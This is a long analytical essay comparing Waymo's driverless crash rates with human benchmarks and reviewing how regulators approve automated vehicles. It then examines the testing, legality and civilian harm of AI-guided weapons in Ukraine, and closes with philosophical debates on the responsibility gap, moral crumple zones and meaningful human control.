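4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.
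5. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, but not for the other outcomes, because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent of them.

The site gives percentages and differences for its main results, and the underlying counts can be calculated from them. A 94.82 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, or 55 fewer, implies that the driverless cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

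| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 percent | 84 to 97 |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 percent | 74 to 94 |

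The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. They leave out the uncertainty in the human figures, so the total uncertainty is greater. Still, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would essentially never have as few as three serious crashes when 58 were expected.

The classification of those crashes is a more realistic concern. If Waymo can't get a police report before it publishes, it marks the case "unknown". If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double, but the reduction would still be 90 percent. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, which covered 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also implied three serious crashes. So the count apparently didn't rise over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes. That may reflect very good driving, but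 some police reports may not have arrived yet.

The airbag figures have changed little as the fleet has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of 2024, 83 percent fewer than the 78 expected. Kusano (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, describes the method as applied to 56.7 million miles and found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of 11 crash types.

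Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Both the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo itself took part in that research.

### The insurers' study

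Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Their study is the best outside check, although it is a preprint and covers only July 2021 to December 2024. More than four fifths of the driverless miles Waymo had completed by June 2026 came after that period.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because their crashes are reported differently. Throughout the study period, companies had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. Human drivers fail to report half of their crashes to the police.

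Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' written accounts. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from all companies. They dropped those that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off as reportable. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did.

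The count includes 80 crashes marked "yes" and 79 marked "maybe". In 64 of these 159 crashes, a Waymo car was driving with no one at the wheel. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | 95 percent interval |
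|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76 percent lower | 66 to 84 percent lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35 percent lower | 4 to 58 percent lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71 percent lower | 37 to 89 percent lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3 percent higher | 87 percent lower to 274 percent higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower | 60 to 75 percent lower |

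The study gives the interval for all four cities combined, and the others are calculated from the counts as before. The Austin result is almost no evidence either way, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo 48 percent better than human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes. The San Francisco result is good but much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

 

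Los Angeles and Austin account for about 45 percent of the human miles in the study but only 11 percent of Waymo's, so comparing the totals could be misleading. Adjusting for this difference changes the result little. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

The researchers' judgement about which incidents to count matters much more. The final sample contains 372 driverless incidents filed by Waymo, and counting them all would make its rate 83 percent higher than the human one. The researchers excluded 308 of them, and 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match the human one. Across all companies, about 16 percent of the excluded incidents had some police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents belonged in the count, its rate would still be 44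 percent below the human one.

The study's analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied both the accounts of its crashes and the mileage. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. The guidelines are sensible, but a check of the study by people with no ties to Waymo would be useful.

The choice of human benchmark can greatly change the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS rate of 1.27. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, and the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo claims that its own rate of 0.67 is 90 percent lower than the human rate, but the difference is about 64 percent if the IIHS rate is used and raised to allow for unreported crashes.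 Waymo's rate is lower on either benchmark, but how much lower is uncertain.

Injuries have fallen partly because some driverless cars are empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more severe crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles and found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries.

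### What the crash rates leave out

Both comparisons exclude freeways, so they don't measure the safety of the driving that California banned in November 2026. Waymo operates in 15 cities but publishes comparisons for only five. None of the five gets much snow, but Denver, where Waymo has been opening its service, does. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

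Many dangerous mistakes never become crashes. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane does not appear in these figures unless it hits something. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to an unofficial copy of a 2026 Verge article. If a patient died because an ambulance was delayed, the death would not appear in crash data either.

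Software changes pose a subtler problem because the statistics are calculated as if every mile were driven by the same car. Waymo pools all its software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few for each. If a new release were as dangerous as an average human driver, it would cause about two serious-injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, and Waymo's overall record would still be more than 90 percent better than the benchmark. The fault would not be apparent in the long-run average for months. This is a good reason to publish results by release, even with wide intervals, and to test each release in simulation first.

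Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can test rare events without waiting for them to happen, but Waymo chose the method and ran the tests itself, and a simulation can only include hazards that someone thought to put in it.

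### Tesla and the other companies

No one can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Without that data, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is "impossible to know how common it is for their vehicles to crash".

Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its taxis in Austin in July 2025, but comparing their safety with that of human drivers requires knowing how far the taxis had driven. If they had driven 250,000 miles by then, the rate would be eight crashes per million miles, far above the human rate of 1.42 in Austin. If they had driven two million, it would be one per million, below the human rate. Tesla does publish how far its customers drive between crashes while using its supervised software, but those figures don't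 show how the software would perform without a person supervising it.

For the other companies, only crash counts are available, not rates. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, 41 of them with no driver, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. They judged 35 percent of Cruise's incidents serious enough to report, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. That could mean Cruise's cars had worse crashes, or that the company filed fewer reports of trivial ones.

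Trends in incident counts can also mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that recorded incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly from month to month while incidents per mile in California fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, but reporting only the first would give the wrong impression.

Jang avoids the problem by comparing the kinds of crash that each group has, which requires no mileage data. In more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, whereas for human drivers the numbers were equal. The pattern held when the largest operator was excluded, although the uncertainty interval was then very wide. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every kind would get the same result, so the comparison can't replace crash rates per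 mile.

Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and place, and to say whether anyone was supervising. This would cost little, because every company already knows how far its cars have driven.

### What regulators require before release

No regulator requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving before a company releases its cars. Such a rule would be circular, because a company can only drive that far by releasing them. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. Countries differ mainly in how much they check before release.

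**The United States** does not require federal approval for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes and lights, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, investigates problems and orders recalls once the vehicles are on the road. States decide who may operate driverless cars. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a public service. Texas required no permit for years, but a law it passed in 2025 requires state authorisation.

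Britain chose to approve self-driving vehicles before they go on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, they must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to allow passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union adopted rules in 2022 under which an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, tests the vehicle and requires reports once it is in use. The rules initially limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Their suggested target is one death per ten million hours of operation. If its vehicles averaged 25 miles an hour, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death to show that it met the target, so in practice an authority has to rely on audits and tests.

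Since 2021, the UN's vehicle forum, whose rules many countries adopt, has regulated cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. The regulation uses a model of a competent, careful driver to decide which collisions the car should be able to avoid. The forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving.

**China** approves automated vehicles through pilot programs. Under a 2023 scheme, a manufacturer applies jointly with a company that will use the cars, and the approved model may run only in designated areas. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two level 3 models, each for particular roads and speeds. Individual cities issue the permits for driverless taxis.

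### Safer than whom?

The comparisons above use the average driver, which is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymos would reduce crashes. It is less useful to sober, careful drivers, whose risk is below average.

A rough calculation suggests that Waymo would also beat a stricter standard, the crash rate of sober, attentive and rested drivers. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol, distraction and fatigue are involved in at most 53.5 percent of fatal crashes. If the same share of ordinary crashes disappeared, the human rate in the IIHS study would fall from 4.06 to about 1.9 per million miles, still above Waymo's 1.28. Waymo also tests its software in simulation against a model driver who is sober and watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their real crash rate can't be calculated.

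Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want to know how safely professional drivers drive, but Waymo says no public data are good enough to show this. Newer cars are another benchmark, because they have better safety equipment. In the insurance comparison, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than the latest human-driven models.

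Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver differs from all of these because it covers conduct as well as results. A careful driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus or drive between cones into a lane where people are working, even if nobody gets hurt. A company's cars could have far fewer crashes than the average driver and still fail the British test, and a regulator could not tell from the crash rate alone which repairs to demand.

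## Can a weapon that picks its own targets be tested and kept within the law?

Regulators can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the cars use the same streets for years and the company has to report their crashes. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record and, unlike taxis, they face an enemy who is trying to make them fail.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

In early 2026, Ukraine began using AI-guided drones to destroy Russian supply trucks far behind the front. By June, Russian troops were painting zebra stripes on their trucks. The stripes may fool a classifier, the software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, though they don't fool people. The engineer Todd Humphreys explained to RFE/RL that a classifier learns from labelled pictures, and a striped truck looks unlike the trucks in those pictures. Developers would have to retrain the software on thousands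 of new images, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A second design, with black-and-white swirls, had already appeared.

The statistics that work for self-driving cars assume that the risk per mile stays roughly constant. An enemy undermines that assumption by repeating any case it finds that the software gets wrong. A classifier that missed one truck in 100 during testing might miss most of them a week after the enemy starts painting its trucks to fool it.

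Software that misses a disguised truck doesn't harm civilians, but correcting the error might. Developers may have to make the software accept a wider range of appearances, which could include those of civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses must not treat school buses as military ones.

Ukraine's own trials were much simpler. In September 2026, its defence ministry tested guidance systems from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by scoring two hits in three attempts. That is a low bar, because a drone that hits only half the time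 has an even chance of passing. The ministry was choosing what to buy in the middle of a war, and its account mentions no decoys, jamming or civilian vehicles. The trial therefore did not measure whether a drone would avoid hitting a civilian vehicle.

A better test would give engineers a copy of the weapon and ask them to fool it, both by hiding military vehicles and by making it attack civilian ones. Engineers could test for false alarms in a day by running recordings of 3,000 civilian vehicles through the classifier. If it flags none of them, the formula used for driverless cars gives 95 percent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000. But the result holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the recordings, and it may soon be out of date. An officer in Ukraine's Azov corps said that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months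 (*Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, The War Zone).

There is also no agreed human benchmark to compare such a weapon against. *Russia deliberately targets civilians with drones* (Diakonov, 2025) describes a UN report on Russian operators who attacked civilians on bicycles, in ambulances and on evacuation buses. Short-range drones killed at least 580 civilians in 2025, according to *Ukraine* (UN News, 2026). A machine that attacked only trucks could easily cause less harm than operators who attack civilians on purpose, but it might still cause much more than a careful officer would.

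### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of war imposes three main duties on attackers. These duties bind people, so the legal question is whether a commander can fulfil them while using the weapon. The answer is very different when the target is a military radar on a platform far out at sea than when it is a man in a town.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A sensor can largely distinguish the radar from civilian objects, because military radars transmit at frequencies and in patterns that few civilian devices share. In a town, a camera can detect a man and perhaps his rifle, but he may be a policeman, or a uniformed soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies these duties, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Making the drone hold fire unless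 its classifier is 99 percent confident may not satisfy that rule, because the classifier's confidence depends on how closely the image resembles its training pictures, and an armed policeman may closely resemble a combatant.

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) similarly concluded that an autonomous drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, but could not tell whether it had found a particular person or whether it would kill bystanders. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but it still doesn't show what someone intends.

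*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can help estimate the harm by counting the people it detects and predicting the blast. The military advantage depends on things the drone's sensors can't detect. Destroying a fuel truck matters more on the morning of an offensive than during a lull, and a drone that has lost its link can't receive news of a ceasefire. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand how much harm the target would justify.

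For the radar at sea, this is usually easy because no civilians are nearby. If the same radar were on top of a block of flats, a sensor could recognise it just as well, but destroying it might kill dozens of people. In a town, a commander could order the drone not to strike if it detects anyone else within 50 metres. This rule replaces a judgement with a measurement. It may be cautious enough on an open street, but the drone's camera can't see a family behind a wall.

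The third duty is to take all feasible *precautions*. Attackers must verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. An uncrewed weapon can circle and look again without risking a pilot, the kind of restraint Arkin hoped robots would show, and it can crash into an empty field if a bus appears. At sea, that may be enough. In a town, the best precaution may be to wait until the man leaves his house, to find out who he is from another source, or to use a drone with an operator. The legality of using a particular weapon can therefore depend on what else the army could have used. A commander may have broken the law by launching a drone without an operator if one was available and could have kept the link, but may not have if the enemy was jamming every link.

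### If one person in 20 is a combatant

Suppose a drone scans a district of 2,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. Its classifier is right 95 percent of the time, for combatants and civilians alike. It correctly flags 95 combatants. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

The result depends heavily on how many combatants there are:

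| Share of people who are combatants | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 950 | 50 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 95 | 95 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 99 | 84 percent |

If an army tested this classifier on a range where half the figures were soldiers, 95 percent of the figures it flagged would be soldiers. To match that result in the district, the classifier could flag no more than about one civilian in 380, instead of one in 20.

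A second check of the same accuracy, using independent information such as intercepted radio messages, would confirm about 90 of the combatants and only about five of the civilians.

The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and a frightened soldier may be right much less than 95 percent of the time. But a drone can scan far more people in an hour, so it has more chances to flag a civilian.

### Legal review when the software keeps changing

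Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers reviewing the weapon ask, for example, whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

The safeguard has limits. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results, and relatively few states are known to carry out reviews regularly. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers also assess a weapon for its expected use. If they approved a drone for attacking warships, it would be up to a commander not to send it over a town.

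One legal review of a conventional bomb can last for years because each new bomb behaves like the one the lawyers examined, but a software update can change how a weapon behaves. Armies usually write rules for equipment, buy it and then maintain it, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that this system never allowed for an update a week later that greatly expands what the equipment can do. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images so that they can retrain them quickly, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet, has switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

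Soldiers also alter weapons after delivery. The Azov officer said that his corps had modified drones with a range of about 50 kilometres to fly up to 250, and that units do this work themselves. He thinks every unit should have its own drone laboratory. This makes military sense, but few of these laboratories are likely to have a lawyer to review the changes.

Not every change needs a full review. If an update helps the software recognise the same truck painted in stripes, engineers could run it against a fixed collection of civilian vehicles and check that it doesn't flag more of them than before. If an update adds a new class of target, or lets the drone make a choice that an operator used to make, the army has in effect acquired a new weapon and should send it back to the lawyers. Directive 3000.09 already requires new approval after substantial changes. But drones with identical hardware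 can run different software, so such a rule works only if the army records which version each drone carried.

### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, has a simpler task than most autonomous weapons. It can circle for up to nine hours and attack without supervision, but an operator sets the area and the radio frequencies before launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, therefore considers the Harpy's behaviour predictable, though it accepts that bystanders could be hurt. In nine hours, a mobile radar could move from a field to beside a clinic. The Harpy's long service shows that armies find it useful, but without a public count of its mistakes, that record is weak evidence that the weapon is safe for civilians.

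People often cite the Turkish Kargu-2, a small four-rotor armed drone, as the first autonomous weapon to attack human beings. The claim comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which covers the fighting around Tripoli in 2020. One press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the panel as saying that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating forces. Another report in the database says the panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

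That describes what the Kargu-2 could do but doesn't establish that anyone used it that way. The panel did not explicitly claim that an autonomous attack had killed anybody. Its members worked mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media, and Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* doubts that they could have known whether the drones were receiving radio commands. The manufacturer, STM, says that the drone uses AI to identify and track targets but needs an operator to engage them, and one of its engineers told CEPA's author the same. STM has an interest in saying so, but the panel gave no evidence to the contrary.

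### What AI guidance does in Ukraine

On most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, the software only follows a target that an operator has chosen. CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for its 2025 study, reports that autonomous navigation raised the drones' success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so a unit might need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine.

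The gain may be smaller than that. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. The official hoped that AI would raise this to 80 percent, which would be a roughly twofold improvement, not a fivefold one. A drone pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "still raw" and said it struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. The defence ministry's trials in September suggest that the best systems can now hit moving vehicles, at least on a test range.

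Use of the technology is growing quickly. The ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, although this could reflect more launches rather than a higher success rate. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of the American-made munitions in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

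A high hit rate could reduce civilian harm because fewer stray drones would explode in the wrong place, but some of that benefit would disappear if a unit used the drones it saved to attack more targets. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which could endanger people living nearby. A hit rate also doesn't show whether the target was lawful. One Ukrainian guidance kit can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but recognising a minivan doesn't establish whether soldiers are inside.

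A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises a strike. In RFE/RL's account, the Hornet's operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further help. The Azov officer said the drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that his corps' policy reserves the decision for a person. At one point he said that a person "usually" makes it. Because the drones already have this capability, a commander under pressure could relax the policy without buying any new equipment.

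Weapons that pick their own targets may already have killed people. According to Small Wars Journal, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, a group of ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without any human decision to attack. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially says it does not field such weapons.

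### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small drone missed a petrol station, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to the Hindustan Times, operators had sent the drone to the area without designating a target, and its software chose one, probably the propane tanks.

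Investigators found no antennas for receiving an operator's commands, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone following a fixed route wouldn't need them either. The stronger evidence is a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted software let specialists read terrain images and the code for objects that the drone had learned to attack. But Rzeczpospolita reports that the journalists saw these computers in two drones that had failed to explode, so the case also depends on the drone that did explode being the same type. Reuters could not independently verify the reports, according to Irtafax's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*.

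Even if the account is right, it is unclear how far autonomy was to blame. People decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city and trained the software to look for propane tanks. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates might have missed and hit the same wall, but an operator watching through the camera might have noticed people sheltering there and steered away.

### Evidence on civilian harm

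To find out whether such weapons reduce civilian harm, researchers would need to compare strikes by autonomous drones with operator-approved strikes by similar drones on similar targets in similar places. For each strike, they would need to know what the drone attacked, whether the target was lawful and who was hurt. They would have to include strikes that harmed no one to calculate how often strikes cause harm. They would also need to know whether autonomy led the army to carry out more strikes.

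The war in Ukraine involves enough strikes to compare how often autonomous and operator-approved strikes harm civilians. If 3 percent of operator-approved strikes and 2 percent of autonomous ones harmed civilians, researchers would need about 3,800 strikes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine carries out that many AI-guided strikes in less than two months with Hornets alone.

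An army could first run the targeting software on drones whose operators still make every decision, and record what the software would have attacked. Analysts could later check both sets of choices against other intelligence to see how often each would have struck a civilian whom the other spared. This would replace much of the guesswork, but it wouldn't show how enemies would respond to drones that they knew had no operator.

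Only the armies have most of these records. UN monitors count civilian casualties independently, but they generally can't tell how a drone chose its target. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), for example, attributes 64 deaths in May 2026 to short-range drones near the front, a category that can include piloted and AI-guided weapons. A drone without a link to its operator may leave no video or log, and its computer may not survive the explosion. Armies could partly solve this by sending a second drone to film the strike, which the Azov corps already does in some attacks.

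Investigators could read the computers from Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted them. Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to make it harder for Russia to copy, according to CSIS, but encryption could also keep out anyone investigating a civilian's death. An army could give a neutral auditor the decryption keys, strike videos and software versions in confidence, and the auditor could match them with the UN's casualty records. The army would have to hand over the records of every strike, because it could make almost any weapon look safe by choosing which records to release.

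## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm?

Even a complete record of what an autonomous weapon or car did doesn't settle who should answer for it. When a soldier shoots a civilian or a driver hits a cyclist, the person who caused the harm usually also chose the act. Some philosophers argue that if a machine chose the act, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

### The responsibility gap

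Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that controlling a machine requires knowing roughly what it will do. If an ordinary machine behaves differently from its manual, the maker is at fault, and if the operator ignored the manual, the operator is. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends on its later experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that no one would be responsible for some of the harms they caused.

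Most driverless cars and armed drones don't learn while in use. Developers train the software, freeze it and can test the frozen version before release. This makes them more predictable than the machines Matthias had in mind, though nobody can test their response to every situation they will encounter.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an aircraft, flown by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow thinks everyone connected with the aircraft has an excuse:

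- **The programmers** may have been careless, but if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. The more the aircraft acts on what it has learned, the less its choices are theirs. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commander** sent the aircraft but did not choose this target and could not have predicted the choice. Officers already answer for artillery shells that miss, but the more freely a weapon picks its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them.
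- **The machine** cannot answer for anything, because punishment means nothing to something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for any adult to control fully but isn't mature enough to take the blame. He believes fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard find the gap in responsibility most worrying where armies use AI to apply force, because the stakes are highest there.

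### Answering for a known risk

A commander who couldn't predict what a weapon would do may still be to blame for the harm it causes, because he usually knew that he couldn't predict it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't foresee which child it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where he had good reason to believe that its attacks would be permissible. In Sparrow's example, an officer who knew that the aircraft couldn't recognise surrender, and sent it against troops who were likely to surrender, would be responsible for the massacre.

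This reply closes most of the gap. The remaining cases are those in which everybody took proper care and the machine still did something no one had reason to expect. Such cases exist without AI, as when a properly inspected brake fails, and people call them accidents. They would become more troubling if autonomous weapons made them common, because an army could then kill many civilians without anyone being at fault.

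Governments and companies can also be liable when no individual is to blame. In many countries, a company that stores explosives must pay for the damage if they go off, however careful it was. Similar rules for autonomous systems would compensate victims and give companies a reason to prevent harm. But paying for an accident is different from being guilty of a crime. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Compensation may be most of what justice requires after a car crash that nobody intended, but if a pilot had bombed the surrendering soldiers, few people would think a payment from his government was enough.

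*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person of high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Such an agreement is better at making people careful beforehand than at justifying punishment afterwards. Punishing a general for something he could neither foresee nor prevent seems unjust, even if he volunteered for it. But a general who knew he might go to prison would want to see the test results, and he could refuse to sign. If he signed without looking and the weapon then failed in a way the tests had revealed, he would be at fault in the ordinary sense. ExxonMobil's rule that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation will answer for also relies on accountability making people careful.

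### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people are often too quick to blame the human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the machine and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened.

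One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light suggested the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

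Arizona prosecuted Uber's safety driver, while the company faced no charges. Hers is a mixed case because she had been looking at her phone. To tell whether an operator is a crumple zone or deserves the blame, an investigator has to ask what the operator could have known and done in the time available. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds would clearly be a crumple zone if he had no means of checking the targets. His approval would do little to protect civilians, but it would give the army someone to blame. A rule that a human must always be in the loop can therefore create crumple zones unless it also guarantees that person the time and information to check the system's decisions.

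### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what control must involve if people are to be fairly responsible for a machine's actions. They set two conditions:

1. **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons.
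2. **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly blame him for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Conversely, someone who presses a button without understanding the machine satisfies neither.

The designers of a driverless taxi want it to keep out of closed lanes so that it doesn't endanger people working there. If it recognises the cones and changes lane, it tracks that reason, although nobody is at the wheel. Waymo's cars evidently failed to do so near Burlingame in November 2026. Tracing is harder to judge from outside the company. The engineer who trained the software to recognise cones may not know which roads the cars use, and the manager who opened the freeways may not understand the software. The company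 might know everything relevant while no single employee does, in which case the second condition would fail. After the earlier incidents and the recall, though, Waymo's managers must at least have known about the weakness.

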